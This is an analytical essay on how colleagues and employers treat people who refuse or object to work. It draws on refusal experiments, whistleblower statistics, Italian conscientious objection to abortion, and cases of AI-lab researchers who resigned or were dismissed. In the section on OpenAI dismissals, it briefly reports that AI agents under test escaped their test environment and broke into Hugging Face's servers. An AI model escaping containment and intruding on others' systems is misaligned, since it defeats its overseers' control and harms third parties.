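In one experiment, 186 full-time employees recruited online chose a hotel manager from three candidates. The researchers had made the white man the best qualified and described a Black man and a white woman in stereotyped terms. Everyone in the analysis had picked the white man. These participants then read about someone who had either picked him too or refused to choose because the task was biased. This person held either a senior or a junior job in the hospitality industry.

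In the other experiment, 134 students worked on a business case over chat with three fictitious teammates, whose messages were sent by a computer. The case was about a home furnishings company that was considering selling handmade rugs, a trade that often uses child labour. Near the end, one teammate either reported finishing their part or refused to finish it because of the child labour. Some students had been told that this teammate was the leader.

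Participants in both experiments rated the person's warmth and said how likely they would be to punish them, for example with insults, pressure or unfriendliness. Both scales run from 1 to 7.

| Person whom participants judged | Warmth if they complied | Warmth if they refused | Intended punishment if they complied | Intended punishment if they refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior employee, hiring task | 5.06 | 3.16 | 1.42 | 1.85 |
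| Senior employee, hiring task | 4.75 | 3.62 | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Ordinary team member, rug case | 5.56 | 3.82 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| Team leader, rug case | 5.61 | 4.70 | 1.54 | 1.68 |

In the rug case, refusing lowered an ordinary member's warmth rating by about 1.8 standard deviations and a leader's by about 0.8. Both effects are larger than the one in the 2015 replication, so the evidence that people dislike refusers looks stronger than the failed replications suggest. However, Wellman and colleagues did not include uninvolved observers, so we can't tell whether participants disliked the refuser because they had done the task themselves.

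Few participants wanted to punish anyone. Even for the ordinary team member who refused, the average intention to punish was below 2 on the seven-point scale. This fits a workplace where people feel cooler towards a refuser but remain polite. It does not show that she loses influence.

The students were harsher when they wrote feedback that they thought their teammate would read. Two coders, who did not know which version each student had seen, scored the messages from 1 (very positive) to 5 (very negative). Messages to ordinary members averaged 3.48 if the member had refused and 1.47 if the member had complied. For leaders, the averages were 2.60 and 2.06. One student called the refuser selfish and never wanted to work with them again. Another praised the refuser as "the sound of reason" and admitted that the group had forgotten about the children. This student had at least reconsidered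 the case, but the researchers did not count how many others had, or ask whether the company should now stay out of the rug trade.

The angry student also had a practical reason to be angry, because each member of the team with the best report would win $50 and the refuser had left part of the report unwritten. The refuser is more like an engineer who walks away halfway through a training run than like Colette, who turned down her transfer before anyone was relying on her. To isolate the moral part of the reaction, the researchers would have needed to compare the refuser with a teammate who failed to finish for an ordinary reason, such as illness.

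People may be penalised less for objecting than for refusing. In another experiment, Wellman and colleagues asked 239 working adults to remember a time when a colleague behaved unethically and they did nothing about it. The participants then rated another colleague who had either taken a stand or also done nothing. Taking a stand lowered the warmth rating of junior colleagues from 4.63 to 4.10 but raised that of senior ones from 4.00 to 4.43. The drop for juniors was no longer clear without an adjustment for how well the participant and the colleague had got on before.

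Most of the people in these memories had spoken up without refusing a required task, which Wellman and colleagues suggested might explain the milder reaction. If so, Farida, who objects but does the work, should lose less goodwill than Colette. The comparison is loose, though, because participants were remembering incidents such as theft and sexual harassment, where an objection is easier to justify.

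Wellman and colleagues attributed the advantage of rank to people's expectation that leaders will take a stand and junior employees will carry out instructions. In an additional test in the hiring experiment, the pattern was similar but weaker for people who had expertise instead of formal authority. Many researchers at a frontier lab have a great deal of expertise but nobody reporting to them, so their expertise may protect them less than a title would. The advantage of rank also means that a well-known senior refuser who is still thriving is poor evidence about what would happen to a junior one.

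### Disagreeing with a group

Unlike Colette, Farida and Tunde, who openly oppose capabilities work, have to argue with a group that wants to go ahead. Schachter (1951) recreated this situation by inviting students to join discussion clubs in which a few members secretly worked for him. The clubs discussed what to do with a young delinquent called Johnny Rocco. Most members wanted to treat him kindly, but one of Schachter's assistants demanded harsh discipline throughout. A second assistant started with the same view and let the group persuade him, while a third agreed with the group from the start.

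Afterwards, members ranked one another in case the club had to shrink and nominated people for its committees. They were most willing to lose the assistant who never gave in, and tended to give him the least attractive committee work. They treated the assistant who had changed his mind much like any other member. This suggests that groups can forgive disagreement if the dissenter later agrees with them.

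The two measures test different parts of the claim about labs. The ranking measures whether members wanted the dissenter around, and the committee nominations come closer to measuring influence, because they decide who runs the club. When Wesselmann and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2014, members again wanted to get rid of the dissenter, though less strongly. FORRT's *Deviation, rejection, and communication* reports that they did not find the difference in committee nominations. Schachter's experiment is therefore much better evidence that groups reject dissenters than that they keep dissenters out of important jobs.

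Schachter also recorded who spoke to whom. Members often talked a lot to the dissenter to try to change his mind, and some later gave up on him. The 2014 data tended in the same direction. A lab that counts how often colleagues debate with Farida could therefore mistake attempts to change her mind for interest in her advice.

Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) measured influence more directly by showing blue slides to groups of six people and asking each person to name the colour aloud. Two members of each group were assistants. When the assistants called every slide green, the four real participants said green about 8% of the time. When the assistants said green for only two thirds of the slides, the figure fell to about 1%, and people in groups without assistants almost never said it.

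Two people with an absurd opinion changed a few of the other participants' answers, provided they never wavered. More than nine in ten answers stayed the same, even though the assistants made up a third of each group, which is probably far more than the share of refusers in a pretraining team. Participants also lost nothing by agreeing that a slide looked green, whereas a team that agreed to stop a training run could lose a year's work.

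In a second part of the experiment, which is more encouraging for dissenters, participants sorted colours between blue and green on their own. Those who had heard the consistent assistants called more of the borderline colours green, including people who had never said "green" aloud in the first part. Colleagues at a lab might likewise adopt some of Farida's views without admitting it, or without remembering where they heard them. A researcher who counted only the objections Farida won in meetings would miss this influence.

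### Challenging a manager and impressing colleagues

Most dissent at work is less dramatic than this. Someone suggests a change, and a manager decides whether to listen. Researchers have predicted both that managers reward such initiative and that they punish it, as Burris et al. (2022) recount.

*The Risks and Rewards of Speaking Up* (Burris, 2012) compared employees who challenged existing practice with employees who supported it. The Institute for Public Relations' *Upward Communication* summarises the two experiments. In the first, 45 business students and working professionals played managers and read an employee's comments. They rated a challenger as less loyal, more threatening and worse at the job than a supporter, and were less willing to adopt the challenger's ideas. In the second, 51 teams of four undergraduates planned how to supply a new music department in a chain of bookshops.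 Team leaders again gave challengers lower ratings and backed fewer of their suggestions.

Burris measured whether managers would adopt an idea, which is closer to measuring influence than anything in the studies of refusal. Managers thought less of people who challenged them and were also less likely to adopt their ideas, but this doesn't show that the low opinion caused the rejection. Challengers ask for a change and supporters don't, so a challenger's idea would probably do worse whoever proposed it. To test for an argument discount, Burris would have had to give managers the same proposal from a known challenger and from a known supporter.

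Publication may have affected the evidence too. In *Companies that quiet employee opinions alienate workers* (UT News, 2009), Burris described an earlier version with three experiments, in which challengers also seemed less competent. The published article has only two, and it is unclear what happened to the other.

Speaking up can also raise a person's status, at least among colleagues. *The Social Consequences of Voice* (McClean, Martin and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes between offering ideas for improvement and pointing out problems. The researchers studied teams of military cadets and ran an experiment in which participants listened to a sales meeting at an imaginary insurance company, with a speaker called either Eric or Erica. Men who offered ideas gained status and were more likely to emerge as leaders. Women gained little from offering the same ideas, and pointing out problems did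 not bring the same reward to anyone.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Burris studied how people in charge respond to a challenge, while McClean and colleagues studied whom a group comes to respect and follow. The same remark could annoy a manager and impress the speaker's colleagues. At OpenAI, two people rank the projects that get computing power, so the manager's reaction would matter more for that ranking. Colleagues' respect might matter more when a team chooses which safety tests to run.

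McClean's distinction also suggests that a refuser could present an objection as an idea rather than a problem. Instead of saying "We should not start this run", the refuser could say "We could start it in three weeks, after this test". The two requests may be almost the same, but the second should do more for the refuser's standing, particularly if the refuser is a man. Only people who would accept some version of the run can honestly make the second request, so Tunde, who thinks nobody should work on it, could not.

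These experiments do not support using one rating to measure liking, status and influence together. Burris found that poor ratings and rejected ideas went together, but in the repeat of Schachter's experiment the group wanted the dissenter out without clearly giving him worse jobs. A study of frontier labs would need to measure separately whether people like the refuser, look up to her and act on what she says.

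### Strangers, colleagues and what is at stake

In the staged experiments, people mostly judged a stranger by one act, after an encounter that lasted minutes. Colette's colleagues have known her for years, so one refusal should count for less, especially if she has built up the idiosyncrasy credit that Hollander described. But the experiments were also too short for small slights, such as not being invited to meetings, to accumulate.

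The stakes at a lab are also much higher. A student who accused the wrong burglar could soon forget about it. A pretraining engineer may have spent years on the work and own valuable shares in the company, so Colette's refusal implies a far more serious criticism. If Monin is right that wounded self-image causes the resentment, the engineer should resent her more than the students resented the person who refused.

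But the students and the refuser presumably agreed that racism is wrong, while the engineer may not agree with Colette about capabilities work. Many people at frontier labs sincerely believe the world is safer if careful companies build the most capable models. Someone who is sure of this can think Colette is mistaken without feeling accused. We cannot learn from the experiments how many of her colleagues are that sure.

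Most participants were students or people doing small jobs online. AI researchers may be more used to open disagreement, though they also have more to lose from it. Whether the listener has done the work in question may matter more. If Monin's pattern holds, a refuser should get more sympathy from board members or policy staff, who have never trained a model, than from the engineers and research leaders who plan the next one. She would then be more persuasive about releases, where a board may have a say, than about training. This is a guess from thin evidence, since the sympathy of outsiders was the weaker half of Monin's results.

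Good relations with a manager may not solve the problem either. Notre Dame's *Concerns often not offered or accepted in close employee-manager relationships* describes an experiment in which leaders saw that two employees had each sent them a message. The leaders divided 100 points between the two to show how interested they were in each. The researchers concluded that employees who are close to their managers often keep concerns to themselves, and that managers are often unreceptive when they do raise them. The managers seemed unaware of this. Colette's managers could like her and believe that she tells them everything, but still not hear her worries about the next model.

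## Evidence from other workplaces

Most of the experiments above were brief, and hardly anyone's career depended on them. Studies of real employees can show what happens over years, but nobody assigns people at random to object or keep quiet, so the objectors may differ from their colleagues in other ways. These studies also tend to record pay, promotions and dismissals rather than influence. Of these, promotions are the most relevant to the claim, because they move people closer to decisions.

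### Speaking up and promotion

Seibert, Kraimer and Crant (2001), in *What Do Proactive People Do?*, collected data from 180 full-time employees and their supervisors over two years to find out why people who tend to take the initiative have better careers. They tested four possible reasons: innovation, knowledge of office politics, active career planning, and voice, which here means speaking up about how to improve things at work.

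*What Do Proactive People Do?* found that innovation, political knowledge and career planning were all associated with faster salary growth and more promotions, while speaking up ("voice") was associated with slower progress. This second link may have been weak, though. In a sample of 180 people, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and it would account for only about 2% of the differences in career progress.

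The order of events is a bigger problem. The researchers measured voice at the end of the two years and compared it with raises and promotions during that period. An employee who missed a promotion in the first year may have started to complain in the second, in which case the missed promotion caused the complaints.

The researchers also estimated the effects of voice and innovation together, which could make voice look worse than it is. Suppose Farida, who does capabilities work but openly opposes it, proposes a new safety test. The lab adopts it and her manager promotes her. The analysis may count her promotion as an effect of innovation, while still counting the harm her unpopular proposals do to her career as an effect of voice.

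Initiative in general seems to help people's careers. *Proactive personality and career success* (Seibert, Crant and Kraimer, 1999) surveyed 496 people in a wide range of jobs and organisations. The more proactive ones reported higher salaries and more promotions, though this study relied on people's own accounts of their success. The two studies suggest that employers reward people who improve things themselves more than people who tell others what to improve. Farida might therefore do better to build the safety test than to argue for it in a meeting. But someone who wants the lab to cancel a training run can only argue for that, because there is nothing to build.

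The results of both studies concern open opposition, and they are consistent with the experiments in which managers gave lower ratings to employees who challenged existing practice. Neither study covered people who refused a task.

### What happens to whistleblowers

Whistleblowers report wrongdoing to someone who may be able to stop it, and they can expose an employer to fines or prosecution.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined all 216 reported fraud cases in large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed about 18% of the frauds. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their responsibilities.

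This figure describes a few dozen people at most and relies on their own accounts. It also lacks a comparison with colleagues who kept quiet, some of whom presumably lost their jobs too, since a big fraud can ruin a company.

Surveys of ordinary workers show a much lower rate of retaliation. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, summarised a 2011 survey in which 45% of US workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had suffered retaliation, up from about 15% two years earlier.

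Some of the gap between 22% and 82% must reflect the seriousness of the cases, since exposing a major fraud is riskier than reporting a colleague's false expenses. But part of it probably comes from how whistleblowers become known. An employee who loses her job has a reason to sue or talk to a journalist, while the public never hears of one whose manager thanks her and fixes the problem.

An example with partly invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 1,000 people report wrongdoing and 220 of them suffer retaliation, the same rate as in the survey. Suppose also that one in five of those 220 cases becomes public, and one in eighty of the other 780. The public then hears of 44 people who suffered retaliation and about 10 who did not. The retaliation rate among the known cases is 81%, although the true rate is 22%.

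The same thing could easily happen with AI labs. Journalists have no story to write about a researcher who declines a transfer and carries on happily with her safety work. The cases that reach the public will therefore make refusing look worse for researchers than it usually is, even if every one is true.

There is also a bias in the other direction, because the people with the most to fear may never object. In the 2011 survey, 46% of those who saw wrongdoing and kept quiet said they feared retaliation. At the survey's rates, a workforce of 1,000 would include about 72 people who kept quiet partly out of fear and about 64 who spoke up and suffered for it. A survey of people who did object cannot show what would have happened to those 72, so it may understate the risk of objecting for a typical employee.

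Retaliation seems to depend more on the circumstances than on the whistleblower's personality. In *Whistleblowing in Organizations*, Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran (2005) pooled 193 correlations from 26 samples totalling 18,781 people and concluded that context might be the best predictor of retaliation. Only some of those correlations concerned retaliation, because the study also covered who intends to report wrongdoing and who does. Personal traits and circumstances predicted people's intentions better than their actions, so asking lab employees what they would do if they disagreed with a training run is a poor substitute for finding out what they did.

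*Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study of military and civilian staff at a large US base, found that men and women reported more retaliation when they lacked support from others. Men also reported more when they had little power, which matches the experiments in which rank protected people who refused. Women reported more retaliation than men overall, and women who had suffered it were more likely to take their next complaint outside the organisation. A lab that punishes internal objections may therefore lead researchers to criticise it publicly.

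The link with support has two possible explanations. Colleagues' support may protect a whistleblower, or colleagues may abandon her once they see managers turn against her. To tell these apart, researchers would have to measure colleagues' support before she objects.

### Conscientious objection in Italian hospitals

Doctors who decline to perform abortions are a better match for Colette, since they refuse a task without exposing anyone. In 1978, Italy legalised abortion during the first 90 days of pregnancy, and the same law lets health workers opt out for reasons of conscience. *The “architecture of distancing”* describes how this exception for a minority became the norm.

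In 2023, 57.1% of Italian gynaecologists objected, down from 60.5% a year earlier, according to the health ministry's report to parliament, *Relazione sullo stato di attuazione della legge* (2026). Objection was less common among anaesthetists (35.1%) and non-medical staff (30.9%).

*“To Be or Not to Be” a Conscientious Objector to Voluntary Abortion* explains that only gynaecologists may perform abortions in Italy, even when the patient just takes pills. When some gynaecologists refuse, their closest colleagues therefore have to do the work.

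Charrier, Bo and colleagues (2022), in *The impact of conscientious objection on voluntary abortion in Italy*, measured the extra load on non-objectors by dividing the number of abortions each performs on average by the number each gynaecologist would perform if everyone took part. If a share *p* of gynaecologists object, the result is 1/(1 − *p*). At the national objection rate of 57.1%, each non-objector does about 2.3 times an equal share.

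The table applies this formula to the regions with high objection rates listed in Gyneco Aogoi's *Numeri stabili ma trend in movimento* (2026), an article in an Italian gynaecologists' magazine. The weekly numbers are the ministry's and are based on 44 working weeks a year.

| Region | Gynaecologists who object | Load compared with an equal share | Weekly abortions per non-objector | Same figure at the busiest facility |
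|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molise | 91.7% | 12.0 times | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Sicily | 78.6% | 4.7 times | 1.5 | 4.5 |
| Abruzzo | 75.0% | 4.0 times | 1.3 | 7.9 |
| Bolzano | 73.7% | 3.8 times | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Puglia | 73.0% | 3.7 times | 1.5 | 7.5 |
| Campania | 71.4% | 3.5 times | 1.7 | 8.3 |
| Italy | 57.1% | 2.3 times | 0.8 | 8.3 |

The ministry concluded that the workload of non-objectors posed no particular problem. The average supports this, since 0.8 abortions a week per non-objector leaves plenty of time for other work. Only 8 of the 349 facilities that offer abortions exceeded five a week per non-objector. The average is slightly too low because about one in ten non-objectors at these facilities performed no abortions, and leaving them out raises it to about 0.9.

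The evidence on career progress, as distinct from workload, is mostly testimony. Much of it appears in the European Committee of Social Rights' *Confederazione Generale Italiana del Lavoro (CGIL) v. Italy* (2016), a decision on a complaint by an Italian trade union. One doctor recalled that an assistant about to compete for a head doctor post was advised to register as an objector. Two other gynaecologists then did the same. Another doctor was the last in the hospital still performing abortions, and could no longer take time off or go to conferences. Others said that objectors had better promotion prospects and higher pay.

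The government replied that each non-objector performed only 1.4 abortions a week on average at the time, and that it knew of no widespread problems with their working conditions. Neither point answered the complaint about careers, because a head of department who dislikes abortion can pass over a doctor who performs even one a month.

The committee decided by six votes to five that Italy had discriminated against non-objectors, according to the Council of Europe's *Processed complaints*. It held that the union should not have to carry the whole burden of proof, and that the government had offered virtually no evidence to contradict the testimony. That is a reasonable way to settle a legal complaint, but it doesn't show how many doctors missed a promotion or how much their careers suffered. The witnesses also weren't a random sample. Many of their accounts came from a publication by the president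 of an association of gynaecologists that campaigns for the abortion law to work properly.

If the testimony about worse careers holds for non-objectors all over Italy, lack of time cannot be the main reason, because most of them perform so few abortions. Either the harm to careers is concentrated in places like Molise, or it comes from the attitudes of colleagues and superiors. The number of non-objectors rose by 11% between 2022 and 2023, which would be odd if performing abortions still ruined careers. But abortion pills have made the work lighter, which may have persuaded some doctors to take it up despite the risk.

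Promotion records would help, but a simple comparison of objectors with non-objectors could mislead. If ambitious doctors register as objectors because they expect it to help them, objectors will be promoted faster even in hospitals where nobody cares who objects. At an AI lab, ambitious researchers may likewise accept capabilities work because it leads to better jobs. Investigators would have to compare people whose careers were going equally well before they chose whether to object.

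### Where refusers are a minority

In Britain, the reported disadvantages fall on the people who refuse. *Understanding the extent of and limitations to conscientious objection to abortion* draws on interviews with people in the National Health Service, where many nurses and midwives have short-term contracts. Some felt that refusing to take part in abortions could lose them a permanent post or a promotion, even though abortion is a small part of a gynaecology department's work. Nurses also found it hard to object without disrupting the day's shifts.

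The interviews could not show how often these fears came true. They did for one nurse in Sweden who had completed a midwifery course. Three hospitals turned her down because she objected to abortion, and the European Court of Human Rights declined to hear her case.

Being in a minority doesn't always lead to hostility. *Quotas* describes a study of 213 health workers in Ghana, in which 37.9% of the trained abortion providers called themselves conscientious objectors. Very few participants wanted to penalise objectors. But this is evidence about attitudes, and people who oppose penalties in principle may still prefer to promote someone who shares the work.

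Refusal is also often partial. In a 1998 survey of 131 British trainees in obstetrics and gynaecology, also described in *Quotas*, 31% objected to abortion in the first three months of pregnancy, but 88% of all the trainees would take part in an abortion for a fetal abnormality. An AI researcher might similarly refuse to work on pretraining but agree to make a model better at finding software bugs. Colleagues will probably react differently to her than to someone who refuses all capabilities work.

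One explanation fits both Italy and Britain. When someone refuses, colleagues have to do more work, and they may resent it. Whether they can act on that resentment depends on how many of them there are and who runs the department. In much of Italy, objectors are the majority, and the few remaining doctors can only put up with the extra work. In a British ward where most people take part, colleagues can make life harder for the one nurse who refuses.

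If this is right, the penalty for refusing should vary between teams at the same lab. Colette would do worst on a pretraining team where she is the only refuser and her colleagues have to finish her work. On a safety team where most people have turned down capabilities work, her refusal would be normal, and the team might instead distrust a colleague who agreed to help with pretraining. But her team's approval would not help her much if the people who decide on training runs disapproved of refusing.

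Abortion work and capabilities work differ in prestige, which complicates the comparison. Witnesses in the Italian case said that abortion work held doctors back, so a doctor who took over an objector's share would have both more work and worse career prospects. At a lab, the capabilities work Colette refuses advances careers, so Henrik has less reason to resent her for leaving it to him. Anyone studying refusal at a lab should therefore record what share of the team refuses, who took over the work and whether that person wanted it.

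Researchers could test this explanation without access to an AI lab by comparing Italian regions. If the local majority determines whose careers suffer, non-objectors should have worse careers in Molise than in regions where fewer doctors object. If they do equally badly everywhere, the low standing of the work is a more likely cause.

### How closely these workplaces resemble an AI lab

The table ranks the four groups by how closely they resemble refusers at an AI lab, with the lab in the top row. The entries are judgments, and those about finding another job are the least certain.

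| Group | Is the work legal? | Must others cover it? | Is it central to the organisation? | Can staff easily find other jobs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI researchers who refuse capabilities work** | Yes | Usually, a colleague or a new recruit | Yes | Yes, if they are experienced |
| **1. Italian gynaecologists who object** | Yes | Yes, another gynaecologist | No | To some extent |
| **2. British and Swedish nurses and midwives who object** | Yes | Yes, often someone on the same shift | No | Harder, especially on short contracts |
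| **3. Employees who speak up** | Usually | No, they keep doing their jobs | Varies | Varies |
| **4. Employees who expose fraud** | No | No, they want it to stop | Sometimes | Probably hard once they are publicly known |

Whether the work is legal matters because a whistleblower who exposes a crime can appeal to the police or a regulator, while someone who refuses lawful work can appeal only to her conscience or to a right to opt out. Italy's abortion law gives doctors that right. No similar law has been written for AI researchers, so the evidence from Italy may make refusing work at an AI lab look safer than it is.

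Italian gynaecologists come first because they are highly trained specialists who refuse a legal task that their colleagues then have to do. Nurses and midwives come second because many of them have less security and fewer alternatives than an experienced AI researcher. But nurses and midwives are the better match on a feature the table leaves out, because they refuse in workplaces where most people take part, as a refuser on a pretraining team presumably does.

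Neither group refuses work that is central to the organisation. Italy had 5.8 births for every abortion in 2023, and about four in ten hospitals with a maternity or gynaecology department performed no abortions. An Italian gynaecologist can object for a whole career and still deliver babies, operate on patients and run a department. A researcher who refuses capabilities work at a frontier lab refuses the lab's main business, so she should lose more influence than a doctor who objects. But she can find another job more easily than a midwife on a short contract, so her managers have more reason to keep her happy.

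## What happened to individual refusers and critics at AI companies

Most public cases from AI companies involve people who criticised their employer and then resigned or lost their jobs. Hardly any involve someone on record as turning down work. The cases therefore rarely resemble those of Italian gynaecologists who refuse to perform abortions and stay in their jobs.

In the first table, "none known" means that nobody has publicly reported a refusal, though one may have happened privately. Opposition counts as partial if the person objected only to some capabilities work, such as building models that are harder to monitor.

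| Case | Refused capabilities work? | Openly opposed it? | Role and influence before | Role and influence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google cloud engineers, 2018 | No, they refused to build a security feature | No, they opposed military contracts | Influential engineers | Google postponed or reduced the feature; later careers unknown |
| Meredith Whittaker, Google, 2019 | None known | No, she opposed military contracts | Ran a research group | Resigned; later led the Signal messaging service |
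| Timnit Gebru, Google, 2020 | None known | Partly | Co-led the Ethical AI team | Lost her job; founded a research institute |
| Margaret Mitchell, Google, 2021 | None known | Partly | Co-led the same team | Lost her job; joined Hugging Face |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner, OpenAI, 2024 | None known | No, he criticised security | Safety researcher who wrote to board members | Lost his job; became a writer and investor |
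| Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | None known | Yes, after leaving | Governance researcher | Resigned; publishes AI forecasts |
| Jan Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | None known | Partly | Co-led a safety team that was short of computing power | Resigned; took up similar work at Anthropic |
| Safety executive, OpenAI, 2026 | None known | No, she opposed an adult-content feature | Senior executive | Lost her job |
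| Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | No, he did pretraining research | Yes, on leaving | Researcher for four months | Resigned; his warning reached a huge audience |
| David Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | None known | Unclear, he criticised the culture | Led the writing of safety reports | Resigned |
| Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, OpenAI, 2026 | None known | Partly | Safety staff, at least one with access to top executives | Lost their jobs |
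| Sofia Liguori, Google DeepMind, 2026 | None known | No, she opposed military contracts | Researcher | Resigned; DeepMind began to reconsider its contracts with staff |
| Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, Anthropic, 2026 | None known | Partly, they warned of extinction | Team leaders | Still team leaders when they spoke; effect on decisions unknown |

The second table sets out the competing accounts. "Not known" means that the company has made no well-known statement about the case.

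| Case | What the person says | What the company says | What else could explain the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google engineers | They did not want to help wage war | Not known | Rare skills; wider staff protests |
| Whittaker | Google told her to give up her AI ethics work | It did not retaliate | Her part in a walkout over sexual harassment |
| Gebru | Google fired her | It accepted her resignation | A dispute over publication rules and diversity |
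| Mitchell | She had spoken up about discrimination and Gebru's departure | She took confidential files | Either account, or both |
| Aschenbrenner | His memo about security counted against him | He leaked information; his concerns were not the reason | His ties to a rival of the chief executive |
| Kokotajlo | He lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | It is proud of its safety record | More freedom to publish elsewhere |
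| Leike | Safety came second to products | It has more to do on safety | A shortage of computing power for everyone |
| Safety executive | The accusation against her is false | She discriminated against a male colleague | Cannot be judged without the evidence |
| Coxon | The labs are gambling with people's lives | Safety and capability need not conflict | He wanted more change than any lab would make |
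| Robinson | The culture is broken | It is strengthening its controls | Working conditions; prior views |
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | They acted within the norms of their jobs | They broke rules on sensitive information | Rules that changed or were unclear |
| Liguori | She was ashamed to work for Google | Not known | Prior views about military work |
| Hubinger and Marks | AI could kill everyone | Its chief executive also wants a slower pace | Their views are close to the leadership's |

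### Dismissals with disputed reasons

The best documented dismissals are those of the three OpenAI researchers, Korbak, Balesni and Wang, which the *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had escaped from their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), Korbak was METR's technical contact and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

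Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it fired him for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that the executive had shared the inbox with her for recruiting, that IT failed to remove her access when she asked, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

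OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026), it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct. As of 9 October, OpenAI had not said what information the three had allegedly mishandled, so outsiders could not check either account.

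All three had spoken publicly about AI risk in the weeks before OpenAI fired them, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026). Balesni put the chance that AI could kill all humans above 10%, and Wang warned about rushing towards AI that improves itself. Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that it let him say so. None of the reports that Tech Times UK reviewed linked these remarks to the dismissals.

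Mild criticism alone probably doesn't explain the three departures. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter about slowing AI development. If signing were enough to lose a job, many more people would have gone. But the three went further than most signatories. Balesni was trying to get several companies to agree on limits on models whose reasoning people cannot follow, which could rule out some ways of making models more capable.

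Balesni says he did this in discussion with board members and top executives, and understood that senior people supported it. That is far more access than most researchers have. Critics of the labs say managers treat such researchers well but stop consulting them. If Balesni's account is right, the opposite happened to him, because he kept his access to the people in charge until the company abruptly removed him.

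The dismissals may also have reduced the influence of people who stayed. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak up because nobody could tell what was allowed. Even if OpenAI had good reasons for the dismissals, an employee who does not know what the three did wrong may avoid outside safety groups altogether. So far the evidence for this effect comes from the dismissed researchers, who have an obvious interest in the matter. A clear explanation of which conduct broke which rule would reduce the fear without requiring OpenAI to rehire anyone.

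The dispute resembles an earlier one at OpenAI. In April 2024, The Information reported that the company had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Two months later, Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had sent a planning document to three outside researchers for comment, after removing what he considered sensitive, and that this was normal at the time. He had also sent board members a memo about weak security. He said OpenAI told him the memo was a reason it fired him instead of warning him. An OpenAI spokeswoman told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his departure.

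Izmailov's treatment makes the case harder to interpret. He worked on reasoning, which is usually capabilities work, although he had also spent time on the safety team. If he and Aschenbrenner did similar things, OpenAI gave the same penalty to someone closer to its main business. But The Information relied on one unnamed person and did not know what either man had leaked. It also described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had joined a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman, so office politics could have played a part.

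Safety researchers may be more likely to break confidentiality rules because their work involves comparing notes with other labs and briefing auditors. A pretraining engineer can do her whole job without talking to anyone outside the company. If so, a strict rule applied fairly to everyone would get more safety researchers fired, whatever they thought about capabilities work. To find out whether OpenAI treats critics more harshly, we would need to know what it does when a capabilities researcher shares similar information with an outsider.

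Google also cited confidential information when it dismissed Mitchell in February 2021. She and Gebru had written *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with outside colleagues. The paper discussed the risks of large language models and recommended research in directions other than ever larger models, so it opposed some capabilities work. In late 2020, managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google staff. She set conditions for doing so and said that if they were not met, she would agree on a date to leave. Google replied that it accepted her resignation immediately, but she says it fired her.

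Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI research, said the paper ignored too much relevant work. Gebru had also sent colleagues an angry email about the company's record on diversity, which Google cited too. Mitchell then searched her work messages for evidence of how the company had treated Gebru. Google said Mitchell had moved confidential documents and other employees' private data out of the company. These events happened so close together that we cannot separate the effect of the paper's argument from the effects of the emails and files.

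The OpenAI safety executive opposed a product rather than capabilities work. KFGO, an American radio station, relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had fired her after she opposed the release of AI erotica on ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The timing is weak evidence that she was fired for her opposition, because senior safety staff regularly object to products and any dismissal will follow some objection. It would help to know how OpenAI handled similar discrimination complaints against executives who had supported the feature.

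Whittaker's dispute with Google is closer to what critics of the labs describe, because it began while she still worked there. She had opposed Google's work for the US military and helped to organise a November 2018 staff walkout over sexual harassment. In April 2019, she told colleagues that she could stay at the company only if she gave up her work on AI ethics, including at a research institute she had co-founded. Google denied retaliating against anyone. If her account is right, the company was willing to keep her on but take away the work that gave her influence. But she had not refused capabilities work, and the walkout is at least as likely an explanation for her treatment as her views on AI.

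### What the resignations show

Leike's resignation is the best evidence about influence, because he complained about access to computing power, which leaders control. He co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much smarter than people. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to the team's work. When Leike left in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough, and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune*, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests. Altman agreed that the company had much more to do.

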